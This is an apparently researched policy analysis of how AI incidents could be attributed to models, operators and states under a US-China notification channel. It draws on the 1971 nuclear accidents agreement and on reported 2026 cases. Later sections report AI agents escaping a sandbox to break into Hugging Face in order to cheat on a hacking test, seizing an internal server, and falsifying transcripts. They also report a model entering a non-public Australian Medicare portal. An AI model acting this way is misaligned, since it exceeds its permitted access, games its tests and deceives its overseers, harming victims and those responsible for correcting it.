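# Attributing AI incidents to states, firms or third parties under bilateral notification duties

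## What a duty to notify asks of a state

Attributing an AI incident means establishing which model was behind it, which person, firm or agency was running that model (the operator) and, where it matters, which state, each with a stated degree of confidence. Attribution becomes a practical concern when governments take on a notification duty for such incidents, which is an obligation, by treaty or political agreement, to tell another state about a defined kind of event. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has since described it as a way for either government to alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. To use the channel this way, a government has to know which models are its own and whether one of them caused the event.

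The trigger of a notification duty is the condition that obliges a state to notify. Some triggers require only something a state can observe, such as an explosion or a radar track. Others also require a finding about the cause, so the duty does not begin until somebody has made that finding. The duty is separate from the channel used to send the notice. Two governments can have a telephone line with no obligation to use it, or owe each other notice without having a dedicated line.

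### The agreement of 1971

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that some observers have likened the incident channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. A written precedent for the channel comes from the same period. The U.S. Department of State's introduction to the *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), often called the Accidents Measures Agreement, traces the treaty to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between Washington and Moscow. Both delegations were worried about accidental war, and they set up two working groups, one on exchanging information after a nuclear incident and the other on improving the direct line between the capitals. Each group's work led to an agreement, and the two governments signed both on 30 September 1971.

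The central duty, in Article 2, requires the parties to notify each other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. The words "any other unexplained" let an officer call the other capital without first taking time to decide whether the incident was accidental or unauthorized.

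Article 3 covers events about which a state may know still less. It requires immediate notice when missile warning systems detect "unidentified objects", or when there are signs of interference with those systems or the communications that serve them, again if the event could create a risk of war. The duty falls on the state that detects the event, which must give notice even if it does not know whether the objects belong to the other party, a third country or nobody.

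The second sentence of Article 2 obliges "the Party whose nuclear weapon is involved" to make every effort to render the weapon harmless or destroy it without causing damage. Nobody can carry out that duty, or blame anyone for neglecting it, before knowing whose weapon it is. Under Article 2, then, both parties have a duty to notify as soon as they know of the event, but only the weapon's owner has a duty to act.

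Article 5 leaves notification of lesser events to each party's discretion. In other situations involving unexplained nuclear incidents, each side must act in a way that reduces the chance of the other misreading its actions. It also "may inform the other Party or request information" when it thinks this would help to avert war. The right to request information is useful to a state that has noticed something and suspects that the other side knows more. Article 4 requires advance notice of planned missile launches that will leave a party's territory in the other's direction. These launches involve no uncertainty, since the notifying state is planning them. Under Article 6, urgent messages go through the hotline.

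Articles 2 and 3 left each state to judge whether an event "could create a risk of outbreak of nuclear war", so a government could avoid notifying by saying that it saw no such risk. Article 7 provided for consultations "as mutually agreed", but the agreement set up no body to review that judgement. This was the only way out, however, and a government could not withhold notice on the grounds that it was still investigating the cause.

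### The assumption of known custody

Article 1 commits each party to guard against accidental or unauthorised use of the "nuclear weapons under its control". No article covers how a government would find out whether a weapon was its own, because in 1971 each government could assume it knew. The two arsenals held many thousands of warheads, but the two states owned them all, their armed forces guarded them, and a warhead can be in only one place at a time, so a count would show if one was missing. The State Department's introduction lists technical malfunction, human failure, misinterpreted incidents and unauthorised action as possible triggers of a disaster. All of these happen within one side's forces or in how it interprets the other's actions.

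An inventory can show whether a warhead is missing, but it cannot show whether an AI model has been stolen. A trained model consists of its weights, the learned numbers that produce its answers. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and a thief can copy them without removing the original. The developer can therefore check its servers, find everything in place and still not know whether a second copy exists elsewhere.

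Most customers of the large AI companies rent access to a model and never hold its weights. They send requests over the internet to computers run by the developer or a cloud company, so an operator in one country can direct a model in a second country against a target in a third. The developer may have good records of the requests but a poor idea of who sent them.

Even those records are missing for open weights, which a developer publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. The developer has no list of who holds copies and no way to recall them. Some holders will train the model further or merge it with another, and the resulting derivative may be hard to link to the original. When a derivative causes harm, one government can attribute the harm to the firm that trained the original and another to whoever altered it.

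Washington and Beijing already disagree about how some Chinese models were trained. The Business Times reported in *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade* that Trump administration officials, US security agencies and American AI companies accuse Chinese firms of systematically distilling American models, which means training their own systems on those models' outputs. Beijing rejects the accusation as groundless. If a Chinese model whose training was disputed in this way caused an incident, the two governments could disagree about the model's origin before they had discussed the incident.

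The governments that signed the 1971 agreement owned the weapons, but private companies own most of the leading AI models. A government may therefore learn of an AI incident from a company, the victim or the press, and may have no independent way to check what it is told.

The duty to render harmless is harder to apply to AI than the duty to notify. A developer that rents out its model can cut off a customer, but it cannot disable a stolen copy on someone else's computers or files that thousands of people have downloaded. Identifying a warhead's owner also identified someone who could disarm it, whereas investigators may establish beyond doubt which firm trained a model and still find that the firm cannot stop it.

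### Third parties enter the nuclear talks

The assumption of known custody weakened in the nuclear field itself once American planners began to consider weapons that neither Washington nor Moscow held. According to *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023), a working group started by Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner published an interim report in 1983 that urged the two governments to set up centres to keep a "24 hour watch" for events that might lead to nuclear incidents. The centres would also exchange information on actions that the other side could misinterpret, discuss nuclear doctrines and forces, and keep the governments in close contact during incidents of nuclear terrorism. All of these exchanges were to be voluntary. The two governments later built centres to exchange notifications.

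Events that autumn made the proposal more urgent. Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September 1983. On 26 September the Soviet early-warning system mistakenly reported five American missile launches, and one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. In November Soviet observers misread a NATO nuclear exercise as possible preparation for a strike. Nunn and Warner then co-sponsored Senate Resolution 329 of 1984, which urged President Reagan to negotiate on the centres. The resolution listed "possession of nuclear arms by a terrorist group or a state sponsored threat" among the scenarios that might lead to a nuclear confrontation between the superpowers.

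The 1971 agreement does not say who must disarm a terrorist's nuclear weapon. The first sentence of Article 2 refers to "a nuclear weapon" without saying whose, so on a plain reading both governments would have to notify each other of an unexplained incident involving one. Under the second sentence, the party that owns the weapon must disarm it, so nobody has that duty if neither party owns it. The continuous contact the senators proposed would not have settled who was responsible, but it would have let the two governments discuss the question during the incident.

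They did not get that much. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to expert talks at Geneva in 1985, and the agreement of 15 September 1987 created Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers with the narrower job of carrying notifications required by other treaties. Some American commentators suspected that the administration had cut the idea down to keep Congress out of the negotiations. But Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports that the US delegation proposed various roles for the centres, while the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping them to strictly nuclear matters. The Americans also worried that third parties might draw the superpowers into war, while Soviet leaders thought mainly about a direct conflict with the United States.

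The narrow version lasted, and the centres have exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under the New START treaty alone. Since 2013 the United States and Russia have also sent each other notices under confidence-building measures for cyberspace. The American centre now shares data on who was behind cyber events with partners in the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. It first did so over the SolarWinds intrusion in 2020, some three decades after the centres began by handling treaty paperwork.

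### The incident channel of 2026

The United States raised the idea at talks in New York on 20 September 2026, a few days before the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, visited Washington. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed "a notification mechanism between the two countries", which The Business Times reported would cover national security incidents. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted on 25 September that the summit had closed without a formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet on the outcomes, and China's State Council published its own statement the next day.

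ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence. China's State Council announced "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". Both also announced a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November according to the White House and in November according to the State Council.

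Apart from the choice of name, the two sentences are nearly the same, and neither contains a verb such as "notify". The governments agreed to establish a line, which is the counterpart of the hotline in Article 6 of the 1971 agreement, but they agreed to nothing that corresponds to Article 2 or Article 3. The United States and China therefore have no notification duty in the strict sense for AI incidents so far, though either could choose to send a notice over the line.

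Bessent went further on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. He described the dialogue as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026), and he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases him as saying that either nation could use the channel to promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models. This is one minister's expectation, described to an American audience. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary did not list model testing or human authority over decisions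 among the subjects of the dialogue.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate more closely on AI security risks and keep the technology under human control. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. On the day of the meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA* reported that details of the incident channel were still due "in the coming days". The one new point on AI came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes him. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from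 the talks contains that agreement. The agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, and would not establish when either government should use the incident channel.

The military talks are held separately. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two sides agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, and a maritime working group met in Shanghai later that month. According to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), a memorandum on accident prevention was still unfinished at the start of December, with a fourth Trump–Xi meeting days away, and differing views inside the US administration had slowed it. Neither government had by then published terms for the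 AI channel.

### What no public text defines

The largest gap concerns which incidents would trigger the duty to notify. In September Bessent referred to national security incidents, the White House to SI incidents and Beijing to AI incidents; in November Bessent referred to serious incidents. These terms differ greatly in scope. A break-in to a company's servers by an AI agent is an AI incident, may or may not be a serious one, and might never count as a national security incident. Berkowitz pointed out in September that it was unclear which incidents would qualify and what notice each side would give the other, and the governments have published nothing since that answers either question. Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria one side could misread a technical event as an attack.

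Neither government has said whose incidents count. The phrase "its models", in reports of Bessent's speech, could mean models that a government runs, models that its companies trained, or models running on computers in its territory. Suppose an unknown person rents servers in the United States, installs a Chinese open-weight model on them and uses it to attack a bank in Europe. China would have to report the incident if the duty depends on who trained the model, and the United States would if it depends on where the model runs. If it depends on the operator's nationality, the responsible state is unknown until someone identifies the operator. The bank's own country is outside the arrangement. So is Australia, where one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics service in June 2026, three months before Washington and Beijing agreed on the channel.

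Bessent's phrase also puts the duty to warn the other side only on the owner of a model. Article 3 of the 1971 agreement put it on the observer, and with AI the observer will often know first. A government that finds an unfamiliar AI agent inside its power grid has the most urgent reason to call, but on a literal reading of "its models" it has nothing to report if the model is not its own.

It is also unclear who would answer such a call. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel, and the nuclear record suggests that staffing matters. In 1995 Norwegian scientists told the Russian foreign ministry in advance that they would launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the defence ministry, for reasons still unknown. When the early-warning system picked up the rocket, President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert, and he and his commanders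 spent several minutes considering whether to activate the cases used to order a nuclear strike. Gottemoeller and Zhukov compare this with 11 September 2001, when the Pentagon's military link to Moscow was down and the Deputy Secretary of State, Richard Armitage, used the risk reduction centre to tell Russia that the American alert was not directed at it. They conclude from the two cases that someone must quickly pick up the message and pass it to the right agencies. They concede that there is little public evidence that the centres have prevented an escalation. An AI notice would need to reach people able to judge a technical claim about a model, and in both countries some of those people work for private companies.

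The last open question is what a government should do after an alert. The 1971 agreement required the owner of a weapon to make it safe, but the AI channel has no public rule on whether the receiving government must reply, may ask for logs or samples, or should hold back from retaliating while the other side investigates. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thinks cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but he warns that distrust could hinder even that.

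## Model, operator and state as separate questions

To establish who caused an AI incident, an investigator has to find out whether an AI system was involved, which model it was, who was running it, whether anyone instructed the harmful act, and which state, if any, must answer for it. Answering one of these questions often reveals little about the others. Investigators may identify the operator and never learn which model the operator used, or the other way round.

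On the night of 11 October 2026, hackers overrode the temperature controls of commercial fridges and freezers across France. The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks* reported that they targeted 700 sites, most of them supermarkets, and that at least 15 fires broke out as the units overheated. On 9 November French officials blamed Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Three days later Bessent discussed the attack at the Heritage Foundation, a Washington think tank. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes him as saying, "That was a Chinese model." France had named an operator and Bessent had named a model's country of origin, so both statements could be true.

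### The five questions

An AI system was involved if a trained model chose or carried out some of the steps that led to the harm. This definition needs a lower limit, because a burglar who asks a chatbot to translate a lock manual has not caused an AI incident. Good evidence would include records of requests to a model's online service, model files on a seized computer, or instructions to a model inside the malicious software. The speed of an intrusion is weaker evidence, because ordinary scripts are also fast. A person could have carried out the French operation in the refrigerator attacks without a model. Experts told Reuters that it looked easy, and the firm behind many of the units said that several were obsolete or had outdated firmware. Sometimes it is unclear whether there was an attack. Food also spoiled overnight at shops on US military bases in the summer of 2026, and MTPR's *France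 accuses Iran of cyber 'sabotage' in fridge attacks* (2026) reported in November that the Pentagon had still not said whether a cyberattack was the cause.

Identifying the model means establishing which set of weights produced the actions and, if that model derives from another, which one. The developer's logs or a copy of the weights can settle this. Otherwise investigators may have to rely on the model's answers, which can contain a fingerprint, a feature that identifies the model. MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Eyes Sanctions Over Chinese AI Model 'Theft'* reported that Bessent claimed to have evidence of this general kind in July 2026, when he told Fox Business that the watermarks of American language models were turning up in many Chinese ones. A watermark is a statistical signal that a developer adds to its model's output. If an American developer's signal turned up in a Chinese model's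 answers, it would suggest that the Chinese firm had trained on American output, but it would not show who had since used the Chinese model or for what.

To identify the operator, investigators can use the usual evidence of computer crime, such as account records, payments, rented servers and habits known from earlier intrusions. French investigators found that the attackers had also used their servers to scout equipment made by Schneider Electric, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Après le sabotage des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026). Claims of responsibility appeared on a channel called CyberbanNews from 13 October, and the servers held traces of Farsi. An attacker could plant Farsi words to frame Iran, so the traces are weak evidence on their own. Iran denies any role, and Reuters could not establish exactly how France reached its conclusion.

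None of those clues concerns an AI model. They do include FOFA, a Chinese search tool that the attackers used to find exposed systems. UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran* also describes a Chinese-made scanning tool, and no one has taken it as a sign that China attacked French supermarkets. A similar method does not identify an operator either. In November hackers struck supermarkets in ten other European countries, and The Irish Times' *The secretive Iranian cyber unit behind Europe’s freezer hacks* (2026) reported on 25 November that nobody had yet blamed a group for those attacks.

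An AI agent may pursue an innocent goal by harmful means, so whether anyone instructed the harmful act is a separate question. An agent ordered to break into one company can also go on to break into a second. The relevant evidence is the operator's instructions, the permissions it set and the log of what the agent did. Most of these records belong to the operator, who has the strongest motive to alter or withhold them. After OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into websites, Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way (quoted in The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). To give that assurance, a government would have to prove that nobody gave an order, which is much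 harder than producing an order that somebody gave.

Which state must answer for an incident depends on the international law of state responsibility, which sets out when conduct counts as a state's own. The relevant evidence is who employs the operator, who gives it orders and who pays it. In the French case, identifying the operator nearly settled which state was responsible, because the Revolutionary Guards are part of the Iranian state. The US accusations about distillation are less definite. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reported that three American agencies described the Chinese firms' activity as "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is a weaker link than an order, and the legal tests depend largely on whether a state directed or controlled the conduct.

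### Three triggers, seven cases

A state can owe notice of an incident without being to blame for it. Whether it owes notice depends on what kind of link to the incident triggers the duty, and there are three plausible kinds.

If the duty to notify depended on the developer's nationality, it would fall on the state whose company trained the model. If it depended on the operator's location, it would fall on the state from whose territory the operator was running the model, even if the computers were elsewhere. The operator and the computers can be in different countries because Chinese companies also rent computing power in data centres abroad, a practice the US Commerce Department moved to restrict on 16 November. If the duty depended on knowledge alone, it would fall on any party that learned of a serious AI incident, whoever made or ran the model.

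Bessent's speech of 10 November fits more than one of these. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes a channel for serious incidents involving "each country's" models, which points to the developer's nationality. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a Russian state outlet's account of the same speech, says either side would warn the other of "serious incidents involving AI", without specifying whose AI. Under that version, a government could have to report an incident simply because it knew about it.

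The table applies the three triggers to seven invented incidents under a hypothetical treaty that binds only the United States and China and covers serious incidents wherever they happen.

| Incident | Government likely to know first | Who owes notice if the developer's nationality counts | Who owes notice if the operator's location counts | Who owes notice if knowledge is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
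| An American developer's model escapes the developer's own test and breaks into a Chinese company | United States if the developer notices and reports it; otherwise China | United States | United States | Whichever knows; both if both know |
| A customer in China uses an American model, through its developer's online service, to break into American firms | United States | United States | China | United States |
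| Criminals in a third country run a stolen copy of an American model against a Chinese bank | China | United States | Neither | China |
| Someone in the United States modifies a Chinese open model and uses it against an American hospital | United States | China; also the United States if modifying a model counts as developing one | United States | United States |
| A Chinese firm's agent, built on a model distilled from an American one, disrupts an American port | United States | China; also the United States if the source of the distillation counts | China | United States |
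| An American company runs an unmodified Chinese model on its own servers, and the model destroys a customer's records | United States | China | United States | United States |
| An agent that nobody can identify appears in the Chinese power grid | China | Neither | Neither | China |

Which government learns first depends partly on where the victim is, so moving the hospital to Shanghai would change that row. In many versions of the case, though, one government would still have the duty to notify while the other had better access to the facts. When an American company runs a Chinese model, Washington can question the company and its customer, but the duty falls on Beijing, which has access to neither, because the developer is Chinese. When a customer in China misuses an American online service, the developer in the United States holds the account records, but the duty falls on China because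 the operator is there.

A treaty could count both the developer's nationality and the operator's location. Both governments would then owe notice of the misused online service, the modified open model and the Chinese model on American servers. Two notices could be useful, since the operator's state could report what happened and the developer's state could report what its company knows about the model. But each government might wait for the other, or their accounts might conflict and cause a dispute. Under a knowledge trigger, both would also owe notice whenever both knew of an incident, though the second notice would add little unless it contained new facts.

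Neither government has to give notice about the unidentified agent if the duty requires a link to a developer or an operator. The same is true of the stolen copy if only the operator's location counts. If the developer's nationality counts, the United States must give notice, but it may know only that a theft took place, while the Chinese bank sees only an intrusion. Neither side can connect the theft to the intrusion until they exchange information.

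The theft might itself be an incident. Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether the two governments' text would count a stolen model as one. If it did, Washington would have to tell Beijing about the theft before anyone had used the copy. A warning would be most useful then, but it would also be uncomfortable, since the United States would be telling a rival that a leading American model had been stolen and that its developer's security had failed.

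Knowledge is the only one of the three triggers that covers all seven incidents, but it raises two problems. First, the treaty would have to define whose knowledge counts. Three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Microsoft had privately tied Iran to the French attack at least two weeks before France did so publicly. If a company's knowledge does not trigger its government's duty to notify, officials can avoid that duty by not asking what the company knows. Second, the trigger may require a government to reveal what it has detected to the state it suspects, which would help a guilty state hide its next intrusion. A short notice that leaves out the means of detection would reduce the second problem.

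### Bessent's claim about Chinese models

Bessent broadened his accusation on 20 November, in his CNBC interview after the Shenzhen summit. Frudd (2026), in The Epoch Times, quotes him as saying that "any SI-based attack that you see comes from these, the Chinese models". The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reported the remark more mildly, as a reference to dangerous Chinese models that "are being used in cyberattacks". One well-documented case would prove the milder version, but proving the stronger one would require identifying the model behind every AI-based attack.

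The stronger version is false if taken literally. OpenAI's own agents entered the Australian government's data portal, and the attackers in the 2025 GTG-1002 espionage campaign used Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. If "attack" means only a deliberate one, the Australian case is not a counterexample, but the espionage campaign still is.

A more defensible claim would be that attackers now favour Chinese models because anyone can download many of them and no developer can cut off a downloaded copy. This fits Bessent's preceding sentence, as reported in Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*, in which he described foreign models, predominantly Chinese, spreading around the world. To support the claim, he would need a count of investigated attacks in which somebody had identified the model, and he gave none. A count of public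 cases might even understate attackers' use of downloadable Chinese models, because the developer of a rented model can find misuse in its own records and publish it, whereas misuse of a downloaded model may come to light only if the attacker leaves traces.

The French attack was Bessent's one specific example. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) reported that nobody had independently substantiated the claim and that Chinese state media denied it. Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor interviewed by Yin, objected that Bessent had offered no public technical evidence. The objection is fair, but Bessent could still be right, because American agencies may hold evidence they have not released. For now, the public evidence that Iran was the operator is much stronger than the public evidence that any particular AI model, Chinese or otherwise, was used.

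Even if he was right about the model, that would not show that anyone in China took part, that the developer knew of the attack, or that the Chinese government is responsible for it. "Comes from" can refer to where a model was made or to who used it in an attack, and a listener who assumes the second meaning hears an accusation against China that the evidence, if it exists, would not support. An American official raising such a case through the incident channel would need to state separately which model the evidence indicates, who appears to have run it, and how confident the government is in each finding.

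Which state must notify the other would also depend on what triggers the duty. If the trigger were the developer's nationality, China would owe the United States notice of an Iranian attack on France that Beijing might know about only from press reports. If Bessent's broad claim were also true, China would owe notice of every AI-based attack in the world and the United States would owe none. If the trigger were the operator's location, neither would owe notice, because Iran is not a party. If the trigger were knowledge, the United States would owe China notice once U.S. officials had concluded that a Chinese model was involved. Beijing could then have asked for the evidence over the channel, and the Chinese developer could have examined it.

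Even the phrase "Chinese model" is ambiguous. Bessent said in July that many Chinese models contained traces of American ones. Together with his November remarks, this would mean that some of the models he calls dangerous gained abilities from American systems. In its reply to the agencies' advisory of 8 September, China's Ministry of Commerce argued that distillation is a neutral technique and that American developers have disclosed using it extensively on Chinese models, according to The National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). If a distilled model took the nationality of the model it was distilled from, both governments would owe notice for many of each other's products, which neither is likely to accept. The simpler rule is to assign a model to the state of the company that trained it, regardless of whose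 output it was trained on.

### Whether the developer's home state should always notify

The case for making the developer's home state notify, regardless of who used the model or how, is strongest for models that the developer rents out. The developer has the account records and can suspend the customer. It can also test whether the model would do the same for somebody else, which matters to the model's other users in both countries. The developer's nationality is usually public from the start, whereas France took four weeks to name an operator. Under this rule, a government could not stay silent on the grounds that a foreign customer was at fault, and it would have a reason to make its developers keep good records and report promptly.

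A treaty could say that giving notice is not an admission of fault, because a government might otherwise fear that reporting a model made by one of its companies would make it look responsible for a customer's crime. The duty to notify would also need a threshold of seriousness, or it would cover an enormous number of minor crimes.

Most of these advantages disappear with open weights. The developer has no account records and cannot suspend users. Its government would usually learn of an incident from the victim's government, and would then have to notify that government of the same incident. The model's country of origin also becomes less informative as the model changes hands. If a Chinese firm releases a model and an American alters it, the model may behave in ways the firm never saw and may be unable to explain.

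The burden would fall unevenly too. The Ministry of Commerce says China has encouraged the open sharing of its models with companies around the world, including American ones. A rule based on the developer's nationality would require Beijing to report misuse by strangers in dozens of countries, while a state whose companies shared no models openly would report only the incidents in those companies' own records. Washington could then cite each Chinese notice as further proof that Chinese models are dangerous. Beijing would have good reason to refuse such a rule, and American companies that publish weights would have the same complaint.

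The home state could have a narrower duty for open models. If a developer discovers that a model it has released will, for example, attack other systems without instruction, every unmodified copy probably has the same fault, and the developer may be the only one who knows. The home state could report the fault, and the state where an operator is active could report what that operator did. Bessent's complaint at the Heritage Foundation that Chinese models "don't have guardrails on" concerns the first kind of report, because it is about what a developer released, whether or not anyone has misused it. But anyone with the weights can train the safeguards away, so the home state's notice would describe the published version and might be wrong about an attacker's copy.

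## How developers and governments learned of incidents in 2026

Governments can only give notice of incidents they know about, and in 2026 they mostly learned of AI incidents from companies. Several developers discovered that their own models had broken into other organisations' computers, often weeks or months after the event. In most of these cases the models were running in the developer's own tests or training runs, so the developer was also the operator and could search its own records without anyone else's cooperation. Such incidents are among the easiest to attribute. Misuse by a customer or of a stolen copy would probably take longer to trace.

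### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, an American company, hosts AI models and datasets for others to download. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into part of its systems. OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack and had switched off the safeguards that make its public models refuse such work. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they found a way out and went to Hugging Face for information that might help them cheat on the test.

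Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish and that the company had already reported it to law enforcement. Commercial models refused to process the attack data, so staff used an open-weight model to reconstruct events from more than 17,000 recorded actions, which took hours instead of days. They still did not know which model the attacker had used. It could have been a hosted model with bypassed safeguards or an open one without any.

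OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its own research systems, and staff saw no connection with Hugging Face. According to the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August, investigators found Hugging Face credentials on 20 July among files that agents had stored in somebody's account on an outside service. When they warned Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the breach. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July.

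OpenAI therefore recognised its own models nine days after the attack began and four days after Hugging Face publicly described it. The two companies found the match within a day of comparing their evidence. Most of the delay came earlier, when neither knew that the other held matching evidence. The activity that triggered the alert of 19 July was not part of the attack, so the search might have started much later if the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone that day.

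For weeks before the attack, OpenAI knew that agents were misbehaving inside its network. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, responders traced suspicious activity to the same hacking test, and on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server. They shut it down and added restrictions, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' communications at the time.

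Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an investigation on 9 September, wrote that OpenAI knew its agents were "exhibiting rogue behavior" and let the tests continue, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). OpenAI's own chronology supports part of this, but dates the company's discovery of an outside victim to 20 July. A duty to report harm to outsiders would have begun on 20 July, while a duty to report a model's escape from its developer's controls could have begun in late May.

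Questions about the models remained after the company was identified. In July OpenAI described one of the two models as "pre-release", then said a week later that it was a research prototype never intended for release. Bloomberg counted three models, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The August report names GPT-5.6 Sol and the prototype, and attributes most of the intrusion to the prototype.

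Researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research published an independent account on the same day as OpenAI's, 44 days after the attack ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Agents had also falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, though only on a small scale. The researchers had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, and they warned that these agents were often unreliable. They did not establish when OpenAI became aware of what its agents were doing, because the company's own investigation was outside their scope.

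Hugging Face had told law enforcement about the attack by 16 July, before anyone could name the model. It is less clear when OpenAI told the government. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. According to a news report carried by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, had received a briefing. Neither account gives a date.

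### The Medicare portal

The attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to review billions of earlier test and training runs. By 12 August, its security team had recorded an older incident in which an unreleased model entered an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The model had been assigned to research medical spending, and when it failed to get unpublished data from another agency, it turned to the portal and read some files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

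Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June and others to 19 June, because it happened on the morning of the 18th in San Francisco, which was early on the 19th in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on almost 100 pages of correspondence released to the Australian parliament, gives all times in Australian time. It dates OpenAI's first message to 10 September, 83 days after the break-in.

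Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI knew of the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. Nobody in Australia had noticed the intrusion. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Only OpenAI's records tied the breach to its model, and there was no evidence from the victim to check them against.

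The last 29 days are harder to excuse than the first 54. Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more before contacting those affected. It already knew that its own agent was responsible, so it was presumably still working out what the agent had reached. He also said that staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI now promises to notify affected organisations before it fully understands what happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) quotes Kwon's conclusion that it is better to inform, "even with partial information". KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* reports that after OpenAI began monitoring training in real time, it alerted New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours.

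The email took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI had sent it to an address that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there opened it on 11 September, about 36 hours after it was sent. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low, and told the national signals intelligence agency that evening. The offices of the prime minister and several other ministers learned of it on 19 September, as did the country's AI Safety Institute. If a duty to notify starts when a state learns of an incident, the state might count from the day a minister was briefed, even though the message had been in an official inbox for more than a week.

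Ministers' staff were also worried about publicity. On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour. Two days later an adviser asked whether the framework might lead to the breach becoming public, and the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. The public learned of the breach on 24 September, Australian time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complaining that it "took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". He also promised to investigate why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

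### Other developers' tests and a German wiki

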